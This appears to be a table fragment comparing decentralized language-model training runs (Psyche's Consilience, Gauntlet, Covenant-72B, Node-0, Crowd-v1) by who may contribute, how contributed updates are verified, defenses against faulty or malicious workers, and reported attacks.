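| Consilience, on Psyche | Approved workers | Random assignment of text; witnesses who confirm that results arrived | Duplicated work with three similarity measures | None reported |
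| 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run | Anyone | Loss scores; assigned-text test; synchronisation check; equal update lengths | – | None reported; simulations covered only a slow worker and a more productive one |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200s | Gauntlet, with updates scaled to the median length | – | None reported |
| Node-0 | Machines that the authorizer accepted | Code check; removal after two failed averaging rounds | Byzantine-tolerant training and checks on each stage | None reported for the run; Pluralis later tested SENTINEL separately |
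| Crowd-v1 | Community volunteers; training not yet begun | Public seed and checksums for the starting weights | No check on updates described | None reported |
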